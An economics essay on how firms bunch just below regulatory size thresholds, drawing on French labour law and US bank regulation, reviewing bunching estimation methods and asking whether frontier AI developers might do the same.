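# Bunching below regulatory firm-size thresholds, and whether AI developers would do it

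## What size thresholds do to firms

Many legal duties apply only to firms above a certain size, and some firms respond by staying below it. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) examines the best-known case, France from 1995 to 2007. In those years, a French firm with 49 employees could legally avoid several duties by not hiring one more. If it reached 50, it had to create a works council (a staff body that management must inform and consult), set up a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information on all its employees to the Labour Ministry.

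Whether a firm gains by stopping at 49 employees depends on how many it would otherwise employ. A firm that never wanted more than 40 loses nothing. One that could profitably employ 200 would give up most of its business, so it hires and accepts the duties. A firm that would otherwise employ slightly more than 49, such as 52 or 58, stops at 49 if the extra staff are worth less to it than the burden of the duties.

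A size threshold is a level of headcount, assets, revenue or users at which a legal duty begins to apply to a firm. Such thresholds are common. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers employers with 15 or more workers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, a bank that passed $10 billion in assets became subject to a new consumer regulator, a cap on its debit-card fees and an annual stress test (*Fear of $10 Billion*, Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2016). Bunching occurs when more firms are just below a threshold than would be expected if the threshold did not exist. In France, bunching was visible just below 50 employees.

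### Why lawmakers exempt small firms

The main argument for exempting small firms is that part of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. Whatever the firm's size, somebody has to find out whether the rule applies, read it, design the forms and train the staff. *Does Size Matter?*, law professor Bradford's analysis of small-business exemptions, gives the example of a company selling securities to the public, which must prepare essentially the same disclosure document, with many of the same legal and accounting bills, whether it is raising $1 million or $100 million. Similarly, a jewellery company with 90 employees told a US Senate committee in 1995 that it had spent $4,000 rewriting its application form and job descriptions because of the disabilities act. A company a hundred times larger might write the same documents for about the same money.

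The benefits of a rule mostly do grow with size. A minimum wage does more good in a firm with a thousand workers than in a firm with five. Put the two together and there is some size below which the rule costs more than it achieves. In the simplest version of Bradford's model, where costs and benefits both rise in straight lines, an exemption makes sense for any firm with

Size < FC / (β − α)

where FC is the fixed cost of compliance, α is the further cost per unit of size and β is the benefit per unit of size. To take invented figures: if a rule costs each firm $20,000 a year plus $100 per employee, and does $500 worth of good per employee, it is a net loss in any firm with fewer than 50 employees. Curved lines move the cutoff but do not abolish it. As long as there is a fixed cost, and the rule is worth having for bigger firms, Bradford's model always leaves some range at the bottom that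 the law should exempt.

The evidence that compliance is a heavier burden on small firms is fairly good, but it has flaws. Bradford cites an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, some 60 percent more than larger firms. But many studies rely on asking firms what they spend, and firms have a political reason to overstate the amount. A substantial 1986 study of pollution control found no clear advantage for large firms, possibly because small ones already had exemptions in law or in practice. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* reports survey evidence that, where requirements are the same for everyone, the burden is heavier on smaller businesses relative to their size.

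Where requirements differ by firm size, the Cato Institute (2024) found that the burden is heaviest on mid-sized firms. Small firms are exempt from many of the rules, and large ones can hand the work to specialists. A firm that has just crossed a threshold has lost its exemption and may still be too small to keep a compliance department busy.

Regulators have fixed costs too. Opening a file on a firm, checking its returns and sending an inspector takes staff time even if the firm is tiny. *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) shows that if the government bears a fixed cost for every firm it taxes, it should leave an industry untaxed once that cost is high enough. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) counts both the firm's and the agency's administrative costs. It shows that tiering (lighter rules for smaller firms) can in certain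 circumstances make some people better off and nobody worse off, provided that compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms. A numerical threshold is also easy to apply. Even *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) that is hostile to most of the banking thresholds it discusses, acknowledges that clear thresholds give firms certainty and let supervisors concentrate limited resources.

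The case for exempting some firms is therefore strong in principle, but the costs of the exemption itself weaken it. The regulator has to police the exemption as well as the rule, firms have to work out whether they qualify, and some will spend money to qualify. Once Bradford adds these costs to the model, the conclusion is no longer categorical, and a particular exemption may or may not be worth having.

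### Notches and kinks

How strongly a threshold influences firms depends on how their costs change when they cross it. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a survey of research on the subject, distinguishes notches, where total cost jumps at the threshold, from kinks, where total cost doesn't jump but each additional unit of size costs more than it did below the threshold.

Shaviro (2010) illustrates a notch with a 10 percent income tax that applies only to people earning $100,000 or more, but to all of their income. Someone earning $99,999.99 who earns one more cent owes $10,000. If the tax instead exempted everyone's first $100,000, the notch would become a kink, and each cent above $100,000 would add only a tenth of a cent in tax.

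A small drafting choice can separate the two, as the US Affordable Care Act's penalty for employers who offer no health insurance shows. According to Garicano and colleagues, firms with more than 50 full-time employees could owe $2,000 for each employee after the first 30. Hiring a fifty-first employee could therefore cost a firm $42,000 (21 times $2,000). If Congress had exempted the first 50 employees instead of the first 30, the penalty would have been $2,000.

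No firm that can freely choose its size wants to be just above a notch, so the data should show an excess of firms below the threshold and a gap above it. Kinks give firms a much weaker reason to bunch and leave no gap. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* uses this contrast to study Pakistan's income tax.

A notch need not be large to matter. In one of their numerical examples, Garicano and colleagues suppose that a firm with 50 or more workers pays a tax of 1 percent on its whole wage bill plus a fixed cost worth 7 percent of one worker's wage. At 50 workers that comes to a little over half of one salary. Yet no firm in the example chooses a size from 50 to 59; those that go past 49 go to at least 60. This looks odd until one remembers that a firm in the model hires until the last worker brings in only what that worker costs. The few hires before that one add almost nothing to profit, so the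 firm gives up little by stopping ten or so short. (Returns diminish rather quickly in this example. If they fell more slowly, the profit on those last hires would be smaller still, and the range of sizes that firms avoid would be wider.)

### What a firm near the line can do

A firm approaching a threshold can stay smaller than it would like, delay its growth, underreport its size, or split into several companies that are each below the threshold. It can also cross the threshold and take on the added obligations.

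Economists distinguish real responses, in which a firm hires fewer people, sells less or puts off an expansion, from reporting responses, in which it changes only the size it declares. Splitting a firm into several companies is hard to classify. The new companies exist and have their own accounts and directors, but the same people may be doing the same work in the same building.

Firms can also combine these choices. *Regulatory Tripwires* lists slower growth, restructured balance sheets, fragmented operations and mergers among the ways banks react to asset thresholds. A bank can use a merger to cross a threshold. If it is going to bear the fixed costs anyway, it does better to land well above the line, where it can spread them over a bigger business. Liberty Street Economics mentions anecdotes of banks that delayed growth, staying below $10 billion until they could cross with a big merger.

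Bradford makes a similar point about firms for which an exemption looks justified. If five identical small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that produces a benefit of 90 per firm, regulating them separately is wasteful. But if they could merge at a cost of 50 and the combined firm could comply for 350, the total cost would be 400 against a benefit of 450. The exemption would then remove the pressure for a worthwhile merger.

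### Why the responses do different harm

The public loses different things from different kinds of avoidance, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as one problem and ask only how much avoidance there is.

When productive firms stay small to avoid a threshold, output falls because too many people work for less productive firms. In the model of Garicano and colleagues, wages also fall because both the regulated firms and those that stay below the threshold demand fewer workers. If wages cannot fall, some workers are left unemployed.

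The regulated activity presumably does some harm, though, and a firm does less of that harm when it produces less. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, builds a model around this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulated firm would make 100 units and do $1 of harm with each, while an exempt firm does $2 of harm per unit. If the firm shrinks to 60 units to become exempt, total harm rises from $100 to $120. If it has to shrink to 40, harm falls to $80. Judging the result also requires knowing the value of the lost output and the compliance costs saved. Kaplow finds that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong, contrary to what most complaints about thresholds assume. Liberty Street Economics raises a related doubt about banks, which is that if very large ones endanger the financial system, regulation that discourages size may be partly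 working as intended.

Society loses less when a firm delays growth than when it never grows, at least if the delay is short. If a firm postpones an expansion by a year, its customers lose one year of the extra output. A firm that renews the delay every year never grows. Where the law measures size over a calendar year, a firm may be able to stay below the threshold that year by booking a December sale in January. Hardly any output is lost, but the duty starts a year late.

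A false declaration of size does not change a firm's output. Suppose a firm employs 53 people and reports 49. All 53 still have their jobs, but they lack the works council the law entitles them to, the ministry plans its inspections from an inaccurate list, and an honest competitor bears a cost that this firm avoids. Some reporting responses are lawful, depending largely on what the law measures. Bradford suggests that a law might use a firm's sales as a proxy where pollution is hard to measure. This is sensible administratively, but the firm may be able to lower its sales figure without polluting less.

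Splitting a company brings legal fees, duplicate accounts and perhaps clumsier management, but these burdens are usually small compared with the loss of coverage. Two companies with 40 employees each, under one owner, do as much of the regulated activity as one company with 80, but if the law looks at each company separately, neither has to comply. A threshold's coverage therefore depends largely on whether the law adds together affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or have the same controller.

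Crossing the threshold and paying to comply is expensive for the firm, and if the duty makes each worker more expensive, the firm will also end up somewhat smaller than it would have been without the rule. But the public gets the protection the legislature passed the law to provide, which the other four responses delay or prevent.

An unusually large number of firms with 49 employees could mean that managers stopped hiring, that they deliberately miscounted their staff, or that one owner has several companies of 49. A count of firms by size can't distinguish these explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. The first calls for a higher threshold, the second for more inspections, and the third for a rule on affiliates.

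California, New York and Illinois now place heavier safety duties on frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Some commentators predict that developers will behave like the French firm with 49 employees, by capping revenue, delaying growth or splitting up. No study appears to have measured such behaviour by AI developers at these thresholds, so any forecast must rely on what firms in other industries have done and on how closely frontier developers resemble them.

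## How bunching is measured and turned into a cost

Economists can estimate what a rule costs firms without asking them, by working out how much profit they give up to avoid it. If a firm forgoes €5,000 a year to stay below a threshold, its managers presumably expect the duties that apply above it to cost at least that much. Researchers can't observe the forgone profit directly, so they infer it from the number of firms at each size. Some steps of this inference are much more reliable than others.

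The technique comes from research on income tax. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) searched US tax returns for clusters of taxpayers at the incomes where tax rates change. It found one cluster where income tax first becomes payable and another, only among the self-employed, at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners. It found none at the other kinks. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) used Danish tax records and introduced the curve-fitting procedure that many later studies use. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) extended the approach to notches, using Pakistani tax returns. This version matters most for legal duties, since a firm that crosses a size threshold usually takes on a lump of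 new cost.

### Counting the extra firms

The researcher first plots the number of firms at each size. With headcount, each number of employees gets its own point. With income or assets, the researcher has to group the data into bands and choose their width. Kleven and Waseem, for example, grouped taxpayers into bands of 100 rupees. The data should come from official records if possible, because survey answers are too imprecise to show a pile-up at one exact figure.

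If there were no threshold, the plot would normally be smooth, and over most of its length it would slope down, since small firms outnumber large ones. To estimate that undisturbed shape, the researcher marks off a window around the threshold, sets aside the counts inside it, and fits a curve to the rest. The usual choice is a polynomial,

N(s) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂s² + … + βₚsᵖ

where N(s) is the number of firms of size s. More terms let the curve bend more often; Kleven and Waseem went up to the ninth power. Continuing the curve across the window gives the counterfactual distribution, the estimated spread of sizes without the threshold.

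Excess mass is how many more firms are just below the threshold than the curve predicts, and missing mass is how many fewer are just above it. The two should roughly match if firms have only moved from one side to the other and none has closed or dropped out of the records.

Dividing the excess mass, the number of extra firms below the threshold, by the height of the curve shows how far firms held back their growth. If the curve has 100 firms at each size and there are 1,000 extra firms below the threshold, they must have come from the ten sizes just above it. The firm from the top of that range is the marginal buncher, which is indifferent between staying below the threshold and growing to its preferred size. If firms differ in how readily they hold back, the result is an average across firms.

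These methods need data on a large number of firms. Too few companies train AI models on the scale that California's law covers for anyone to fit such a curve to them, so a forecast of their behaviour has to start from the marginal buncher's choice instead.

### A worked example

Suppose each firm has a size that would maximize its profit if there were no threshold, and that being d employees short of that size costs it (k/2)d² a year. The loss grows with the square of d because each hire adds less profit as the firm approaches that size. If k is €100, a firm one employee short loses €50 a year, a firm five short loses €1,250, and a firm ten short loses €5,000.

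Now let a duty begin at 50 employees and cost F = €5,000 a year, whatever the firm's size above that point. A firm that would like 53 employees can stop at 49, four short, and lose €800. That is much cheaper than the duty, so it stops. One that would like 65 would lose €12,800 by stopping, so it hires and complies. For the marginal buncher the two costs are equal:

(k/2)d² = F, and therefore d = √(2F/k)

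With these figures, d is √(10,000/100), or 10, so the marginal buncher would have had 59 employees. If that firm, which is indifferent between the two sizes, stays at 49, then every firm that would have had between 50 and 59 employees has 49 instead. With 100 firms expected at each size, the plot shows 1,100 firms at 49 and none from 50 to 59. The excess mass and the missing mass are both 1,000 firms.

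The bunch grows with the square root of the duty's cost. Quadrupling the cost to €20,000 a year would only double d to 20 and the excess to 2,000 firms. At €200 a year, firms would still stay up to two employees smaller than they otherwise would.

A researcher works in the opposite direction, starting from the 1,100 firms at 49. Taking away the 100 that the curve predicts leaves 1,000, and dividing by 100 gives d = 10. If the researcher knows that k is €100, the cost of the duty follows:

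F = (k/2)d² = 50 × 100 = €5,000

Squaring d magnifies any mistake in the curve. If the true counterfactual was 80 firms at each size, the excess would be 1,020 firms, d would be 12.75, and F would be about €8,100. The researcher would have drawn the curve 25 percent too high and understated the cost by nearly 40 percent.

### Firms in the dominated range

In the dominated range, the sizes just above a notch, a firm earns less than it would by staying at the threshold. In the worked example, this range runs from 50 to 58 employees, and a firm with 59 earns the same as it would at the threshold.

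With a tax, anyone can calculate the dominated range from the tax schedule. Shaviro's illustration is a 10 percent tax that applies to all of a person's income once it reaches $100,000. Somebody who earns $105,000 keeps $94,500, but could keep almost $100,000 by earning just under the threshold. The dominated range ends at about $111,111, where take-home pay is back to $100,000. Earning an amount in this range makes no sense, whatever a person's taste for work or leisure, because earning just under $100,000 would give them more money and more free time. Some people who would have earned more than $111,111 will also bunch, because they value the extra free time more than the small amount of money they lose.

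The dominated range is usually not empty, though it ought to be. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of Kleven and Waseem's paper, estimates that between 50 and 80 percent of the self-employed taxpayers in these ranges, and about 90 percent of the wage earners, failed to respond to the notch. Taxpayers who had filed returns before were less likely to be in a dominated range, and those who had made the mistake once were more likely to make it again, which suggests that many had not understood the tax schedule.

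Firms have similar reasons, and some of their own. A manager may learn of a duty only after making the fiftieth hire, and getting back to 49 then means dismissing somebody, with severance pay and ill feeling. Some firms also have to hire several people at once. If a firm with 43 employees can expand only by opening a second shop with a staff of 11, it must choose between 43 and 54. On the figures above, staying at 43 when it would like 54 costs €6,050 a year, so it opens the shop and pays the €5,000. A firm growing from 45 employees to 80 also has to pass through the fifties, perhaps on the day of the count.

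These frictions make a duty look cheaper than it is. Suppose half of the firms that would gain by stopping at 49 don't do so. The excess mass falls to 500, d falls to 5, and the formula gives an F of €1,250, a quarter of the true figure. Kleven and Waseem, who study taxpayers rather than firms, correct for this by using those who remain in the dominated range. If half of those expected there remain, half are unresponsive, and dividing the excess of 500 by the responsive share, 0.5, restores it to 1,000. They estimate that without frictions, bunching would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners.

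Kleven and Waseem regard the correction as a minimum because it misses some of those who would gain too little from bunching to bother. In the worked example, stopping at 49 employees is worth €4,950 a year to a firm that would otherwise have 50, but only €950 to one that would have 58, so more firms like the second will stay above the threshold. For a maximum, they find the point above the notch where the actual counts rejoin the fitted curve, and assume that only friction kept anyone between the notch and that point from bunching. They trust this estimate less because it depends on the fitted curve being right over a long stretch.

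A kink has no dominated range, so this correction isn't available, and a strong response reduced by frictions looks the same as a weak one. Chetty and colleagues found that larger kinks in the Danish tax system produced larger measured responses, even relative to the size of the tax change, as one would expect if people ignore small gains. The same could happen at a size threshold. If holding a firm at 49 takes €1,000 worth of management time a year, a duty that costs €800 will produce no bunching, and the smooth plot would not show that the duty is free.

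### How far to trust the curve

Inside the window, the fitted curve is an extrapolation that nobody can check, because the threshold has changed the counts there. This matters because the size of a bunch depends both on how far firms hold back and on how many would otherwise have been just above the threshold. An excess of 1,000 firms could have come from ten sizes above the threshold with 100 firms each, or from five sizes with 200 each. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2021) proves that at a kink, any degree of responsiveness above zero can fit the data perfectly if one can freely choose the unobserved part of the distribution.

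Saez and Kleven's defence is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so its exact shape hardly matters. Blomquist and colleagues answer that this is circular, because whether the stretch is short depends on how far people hold back, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

They also show the problem in data that Saez had studied, the tax returns of American married couples from the 1960s. These couples faced a kink at the income where the tax rate rose from zero to an average of 16 percent. The elasticity of income is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps rises by 1 percent. Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.088 with a window of $1,000 on either side of the kink, and 0.390 with $4,000 on either side. The polynomial method moves from 0.156 to 0.454. Researchers generally choose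 the window by looking at the graph, so the estimate depends heavily on a judgment made by eye. When Blomquist and colleagues assumed only that the hidden distribution stays between its heights at the two edges of the window, the widest window allowed any elasticity from zero to 1.516, a range too wide to be of much use.

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, accept the logic but are more optimistic about the practice. A researcher who assumes a limit on how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall gets a range of possible elasticities. For married self-employed people at the tax-credit kink, a conservative limit gives an elasticity of at least 0.48, a method that also uses taxpayers' observed characteristics gives 0.55, and Saez's approximation gives 0.77. For unmarried self-employed people, the choice of assumption made little difference. Bertanha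 et al. recommend running all the methods to see whether the answer changes, which seems right and takes little effort.

They also prove that, if nobody makes mistakes, the elasticity can be calculated from the width of the empty gap above a notch, whatever the hidden distribution. This is not possible with a kink. Blomquist and colleagues accept the proof but think it is of little use, because real data rarely contain an empty gap and because the result depends on a particular formula for people's preferences. The large number of taxpayers in Pakistan who stayed in the dominated range supports their point about the gap.

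Uncertainty about the curve is often tolerable for firm sizes. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) points out that many thresholds lie in the right-hand tail of a distribution, where a steady decline is the natural assumption. Suppose a researcher finds an excess of 1,000 firms at 49 and assumes only that the expected number at each size from 50 upwards was between 90 and 110. Then d is between about 9 and 11, and F between about €4,100 and €6,200. That range is narrow enough for most policy arguments. A threshold close to the peak of the distribution, or at a size where firms cluster for some other reason, would be much harder to deal with.

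### Round numbers and earlier years

People like round numbers, and lawmakers put thresholds at them. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed taxpayers in the Pakistani data reported their income in even thousands of rupees, so some of the pile-up at a notch would be there without any tax. Kleven and Waseem therefore measured the pile-ups at similar round figures where the tax did not change, such as 250,000 rupees, and counted only the excess beyond them as a response. The figures they compared had to be round in the same way. For example, more people report an income of 240,000 rupees than 230,000, because 240,000 is 20,000 a month.

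With headcounts, the bias can go the other way. If a duty begins at 50 employees and a manager rounds 48 or 49 up to 50, the firm is wrongly counted as subject to the duty, which hides part of the bunching below 50.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, applied the same check to US banks. They found excess numbers of banks just below the asset thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, and none around $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began. They also found no excess below the act's thresholds in the years before it passed.

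Comparing years is more informative than comparing round numbers, because an observed distribution can replace the assumed curve. The 2017 working-paper version of Blomquist and colleagues shows that a change in the tax schedule can identify the elasticity without any assumption about the shape of people's preferences, as long as those preferences stay the same between schedules. A country or state without the threshold can also provide the observed distribution. Pakistan provided a direct test in 2008, when a reform in effect removed the notches for wage earners. The bunching at the old notches and the missing mass above them both disappeared.

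The main weakness of this comparison is its assumption that nothing else changed between the two periods. A recession can shift the whole distribution of firm sizes, and so can inflation when a law fixes its threshold in money. Prices in Pakistan were rising by 8 to 20 percent a year, so a bracket that applied to well-paid people one year soon applied to less well-paid people. If a legislature announces a threshold long before it takes effect, some firms may adjust early, and the "before" years will then include part of the response. Other firms may take years to adjust, and a comparison made too soon will miss them.

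### From employees to euros

Even if the curve is right and firms did hold back by up to ten employees, the researcher still needs to know what that cost them. In a tax study, anyone can look up the size of the notch, so only the taxpayer's responsiveness is unknown. With a works council or a safety committee, the cost of crossing the threshold is unknown as well, and the researcher can infer only the ratio of F to k from the bunch. A big bunch may therefore mean that the duty is expensive or that staying small is cheap. For example, an excess of 1,000 firms fits a duty of €5,000 with k at €100, but it fits equally well a duty of €10,000 with k at €200, or one of €1,000 with k at €20.

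Heavy bunching can also occur when people are not very responsive to taxes. Kleven and Waseem found heavy bunching among self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan, but elasticities of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Notches create such a strong incentive that even people who barely react to ordinary tax rates will adjust to avoid one.

The figure for k has to come from outside the bunch, usually from a model of how the firm makes its money. Alvero and colleagues treat regulation as a tax τ on a bank's profit. If g is the size that the marginal bank would have chosen, divided by the threshold, their condition for indifference amounts to

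τ = 1 − (1 + ln g)/g

For a marginal bank that would otherwise have been 9.7 percent over the line, this comes to about 0.4 percent of profit. When g is close to 1, the formula is roughly half the square of the proportional shortfall, as in the worked example but with profit in place of euros. It has no separate k because the form they chose for a bank's funding costs already determines how quickly profit falls as the bank shrinks. Their estimate did not change when they tested a different assumption about the spread of bank sizes, but that test did not check how quickly profit falls. If profit falls more slowly than in their model, banks gave up less by staying below the line, and the true cost of regulation is lower than the estimate.

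What a firm gives up also depends on how it stays below the threshold. The worked example assumes that firms actually employ fewer people. A firm that only under-declares its staff risks a fine and may have to keep two sets of records, so its k could be very small. If most of the 1,000 firms at 49 were misreporting, a researcher who valued their missing employees at the full €100 would greatly overstate the cost of the duty.

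A second set of records can sometimes separate real changes in income from misreporting. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income on Pakistani wage earners' returns with the wages their employers reported independently, which are harder to falsify. About two-thirds of the bunching also appeared in the employers' figures, so Kleven and Waseem classed that share as real. Saez had no such check for self-employed Americans, and he noted that a simple model of tax evasion could explain what he found.

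## The French 50-employee threshold

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French duties at 50 employees cost 3.4 percent of GDP. They inferred this largely from the headcounts firms reported on their tax returns. Later research with social-security records suggests that many firms near the threshold understated those headcounts, so it is unclear how much of the estimated cost is real.

### What began at 50 employees

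The rules were fairly stable from 2000 to 2015, according to Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Garicano and colleagues and Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *L’impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille*, list the main duties. Besides the works council, the safety committee, the union representative (if the workers wanted one) and the reports to the Labour Ministry, a firm that reached 50 employees had to:

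- give the works council a budget of at least 0.2 percent of payroll, and its members paid time off
- share profits with its staff, in years when its return on equity was above 5 percent
- draw up a social plan (measures to limit job losses and help those dismissed) if it made about ten or more people redundant
- accept more liability for accidents at work
- carry out a formal career assessment for each worker over 45
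- have an outside auditor certify its accounts, though this also depended on sales and assets.

Several of these duties began well after the fiftieth hire. In 2015, for example, the law required a works council only if a firm had reached 50 employees in at least 12 months of the previous three years, and then gave the firm another year to hold the election. For this purpose, the labour code used full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers counted as one employee.

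### From headcounts to a 2.3 percent tax

Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) report that 1,213 firms declared 49 employees on their tax returns for 2018 and only 537 declared 50. Their paper, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, comes from the government policy institute France Stratégie. In the returns for 2005, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found 2.4 firms at 49 employees for every one at 50.

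Garicano and colleagues had tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year. Their main estimate uses manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. In their model, a manager of ability α with n workers produces αn^θ. The exponent θ is below 1 because a manager's attention is limited, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. More able managers get more out of each worker, so they run larger firms, while people with little managerial ability do better as employees. They model the law as a tax on the wages of any firm with more than 49 workers, possibly with a fixed cost as well.

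Without the law, the number of firms of size n would be proportional to n^−β, a pattern called a power law. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. Garicano and colleagues estimate β at about 1.8, so doubling the size divides the number of firms by about 3.5. The French data follow such a line up to about 46 employees, but there are more firms than the line predicts just below 50 and fewer just above. From about 59 employees, the data follow a second line, parallel to the first but lower.

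The gap between the two lines determines the estimate of the tax. If τ is one plus the tax rate, the number of firms at each size on the lower line, as a share of what the upper line would predict, is

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

With β at 1.8 and θ at 0.8, the paper's main assumption, the exponent is −4. A 2.3 percent tax then reduces the number of firms at every size above the gap by about 9 percent.

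They expected the fixed cost to be positive but estimated it at minus 0.94 of one worker's annual wage. One explanation they offer is that collecting information for the ministry also helps a firm run itself better. The total cost at 50 employees is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one salary. At their average wage of €31,912, that is roughly €6,700 a year. A firm with 200 employees would pay about €117,000. Most of the estimated burden therefore falls on firms far from the threshold, and the evidence for that burden comes from the lower line rather than the pile-up at 49.

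The tax rate depends heavily on θ. It falls to 0.7 percent when θ is 0.9 and rises to 5.9 percent when θ is 0.5. When Garicano and colleagues keep θ at 0.8, the rate also varies by industry, from 0.8 percent in business services to 3.5 percent in transport. The estimated loss of GDP changes less with θ, and is 3.3 percent instead of 3.4 percent when θ is 0.5.

### Why the cost depends on wages

A 2.3 percent tax on labour need not reduce output by much if wages can fall until other firms hire the workers that large firms shed. When wages are fully flexible in the model, they fall by 1.8 percent. This makes labour cheaper for small firms, which don't pay the tax, and they grow by 9 percent. Large firms pay the tax on a lower wage, so their labour costs rise by only about 0.5 percent and they shrink by 2.5 percent. Hardly any jobs disappear overall. Some people now work for less able managers,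 but the lost output is only 0.02 percent of GDP.

Nearly all of the 1.3 percent loss with flexible wages is therefore the tax itself. The tax represents managers' time, union officials' pay, lawyers' fees and other compliance costs, and no government collects it. Garicano and colleagues count all of it as waste because workers who valued the protections should accept lower wages at firms that provide them, and wages do not drop above 50 employees. They acknowledge that the duties may have benefits outside the firm, for example if safety committees prevent accidents and so reduce public health spending.

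French wages can't fall so freely, because the minimum wage is high and collective agreements cover about 90 percent of workers. In the main estimate, wages fall by about 1.3 percent, which is 70 percent of the fall there would be if they were flexible. Large firms' labour costs then rise by about 1 percent, and the firms shrink by 5 percent, twice as much as with flexible wages. Small firms' labour costs fall by less, so these firms grow by 6 percent instead of 9 and don't absorb everyone the large firms let go. About 140,000 jobs disappear, and the lost output raises the total loss to 3.4 percent of GDP.

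Garicano and colleagues chose 70 percent to fit the difference between French and American structural unemployment. Since only the 50-employee duties cause unemployment in their model, this appears to imply that those duties cause the whole difference, which is hard to believe. However, a method based on minimum-wage research gave 67 percent, and one based on the French finance ministry's model gave 62 percent. If wages were less flexible, the loss would be larger.

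Workers lose most in every version, through lower wages or unemployment. Large firms lose less, and small firms gain because labour is cheaper and they are exempt. With flexible wages, small firms' profits rise by about 7 percent. The duties thus transfer income from workers to the owners of small firms.

In a 2013 working paper that used only data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues had estimated the loss at below 1 percent of GDP with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones. In both versions, the wage assumption changes the result by several percentage points of GDP, and firm counts can't show which assumption is right.

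### The smaller INSEE estimate

In a study for the national statistics office INSEE, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier estimated what the mix of firm sizes would be if the duties at 10, 20 and 50 employees phased in gradually. They used the tax data for 2005 and 2006 to calculate how likely firms of each size were to grow or shrink within a year. They then smoothed out the irregularities in these probabilities near the thresholds and calculated the mix of sizes that would result if the smoothed probabilities applied indefinitely.

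The smoothing raises the chance that a firm with 49 employees reaches 50 within a year by 14 percentage points. But few firms are that close to the threshold, and the share of all firms with fewer than ten employees falls by only 0.4 points. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier's summary of the work, *Les seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (2011), compares France with Germany. Among firms with 10 to 249 employees, 14 percent had more than 50 in France and 18 percent in Germany. The thresholds could explain at most 0.3 points of that difference.

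These results are closer to those of Garicano and colleagues than they seem. In the INSEE simulation, firms with 50 to 249 employees go from 0.81 to 0.87 percent of all firms. That share is tiny, but the increase means about 7 percent more mid-sized firms, not far from the 9 percent gap between the two lines. The studies also measure different things. Garicano and colleagues object that the INSEE method treats the regulation as a fixed cost and so omits any cost that rises with each worker. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier say that they measure only the effect of the sudden steps, not the overall effect of rules that become heavier as firms grow.

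They also meant their estimate as an upper limit, so they chose the tax data, where the thresholds were most visible. In the social-security records for the same firms, there were only 1.2 firms with 49 employees for every firm with 50, and firms just below the thresholds were about as likely to grow as those just above. They suspected that some employers were under-reporting their headcount, but could not see a reason to, since no tax depended on it.

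### Two headcounts for the same firm

French employers reported their staff numbers to the state in two ways. In an annex to the tax return, a firm entered the average of its headcounts on the last day of each quarter. In its social-security declarations, it listed every employee separately, with pay, hours and dates of employment. These declarations determine people's pensions and benefits, and inspectors look for workers that employers have left out. The tax authority neither used nor checked the figure in the annex, and about a third of returns omit it, according to Mikayelyan and colleagues.

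As with the Pakistani wage earners, the second source can separate real responses from false reports. A firm that really stops at 49 employees adds to the bunching in both datasets, while one that employs 53 and declares 49 adds to it only in the tax data.

To compare the same measure in both datasets, Askenazy and colleagues used the individual job records to recalculate the headcount each firm should have entered on its tax return, on the same quarterly dates. The pile-up at 49 disappeared. They also found no pile-up at 49 in full-time equivalents, the measure the labour code uses.

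Careless counting explains some of the difference between the sources. Even among firms with 30 or 40 employees, which had little to gain from misreporting, only 10 to 20 percent declared exactly the recalculated number, although about half were within one employee of it. But carelessness should not suddenly increase at a legal threshold. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent as the recalculated size approached 50. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, under-reporting by exactly two jumped among firms with 51, and so on, each giving a declared size of 49. The pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

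The social-security records could be the inaccurate source instead, blurring a genuine pile-up at 49. If they showed 50 employees at some firms that really had 49, they would also show 48 at others. There would then be a spike at 48 of firms that seemed to over-report by one, matching the spike at 50 of firms that seemed to under-report by one. Askenazy and colleagues found no spike at 48.

They also offer an answer to the question that puzzled Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier. The works council and profit-sharing requirements legally depended on full-time equivalents but in practice followed the declared headcount. The share of single-site firms with a works council, or at least a report of an election for one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared size reached 50. It did not jump when the full-time-equivalent size reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents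 had filed no election report.

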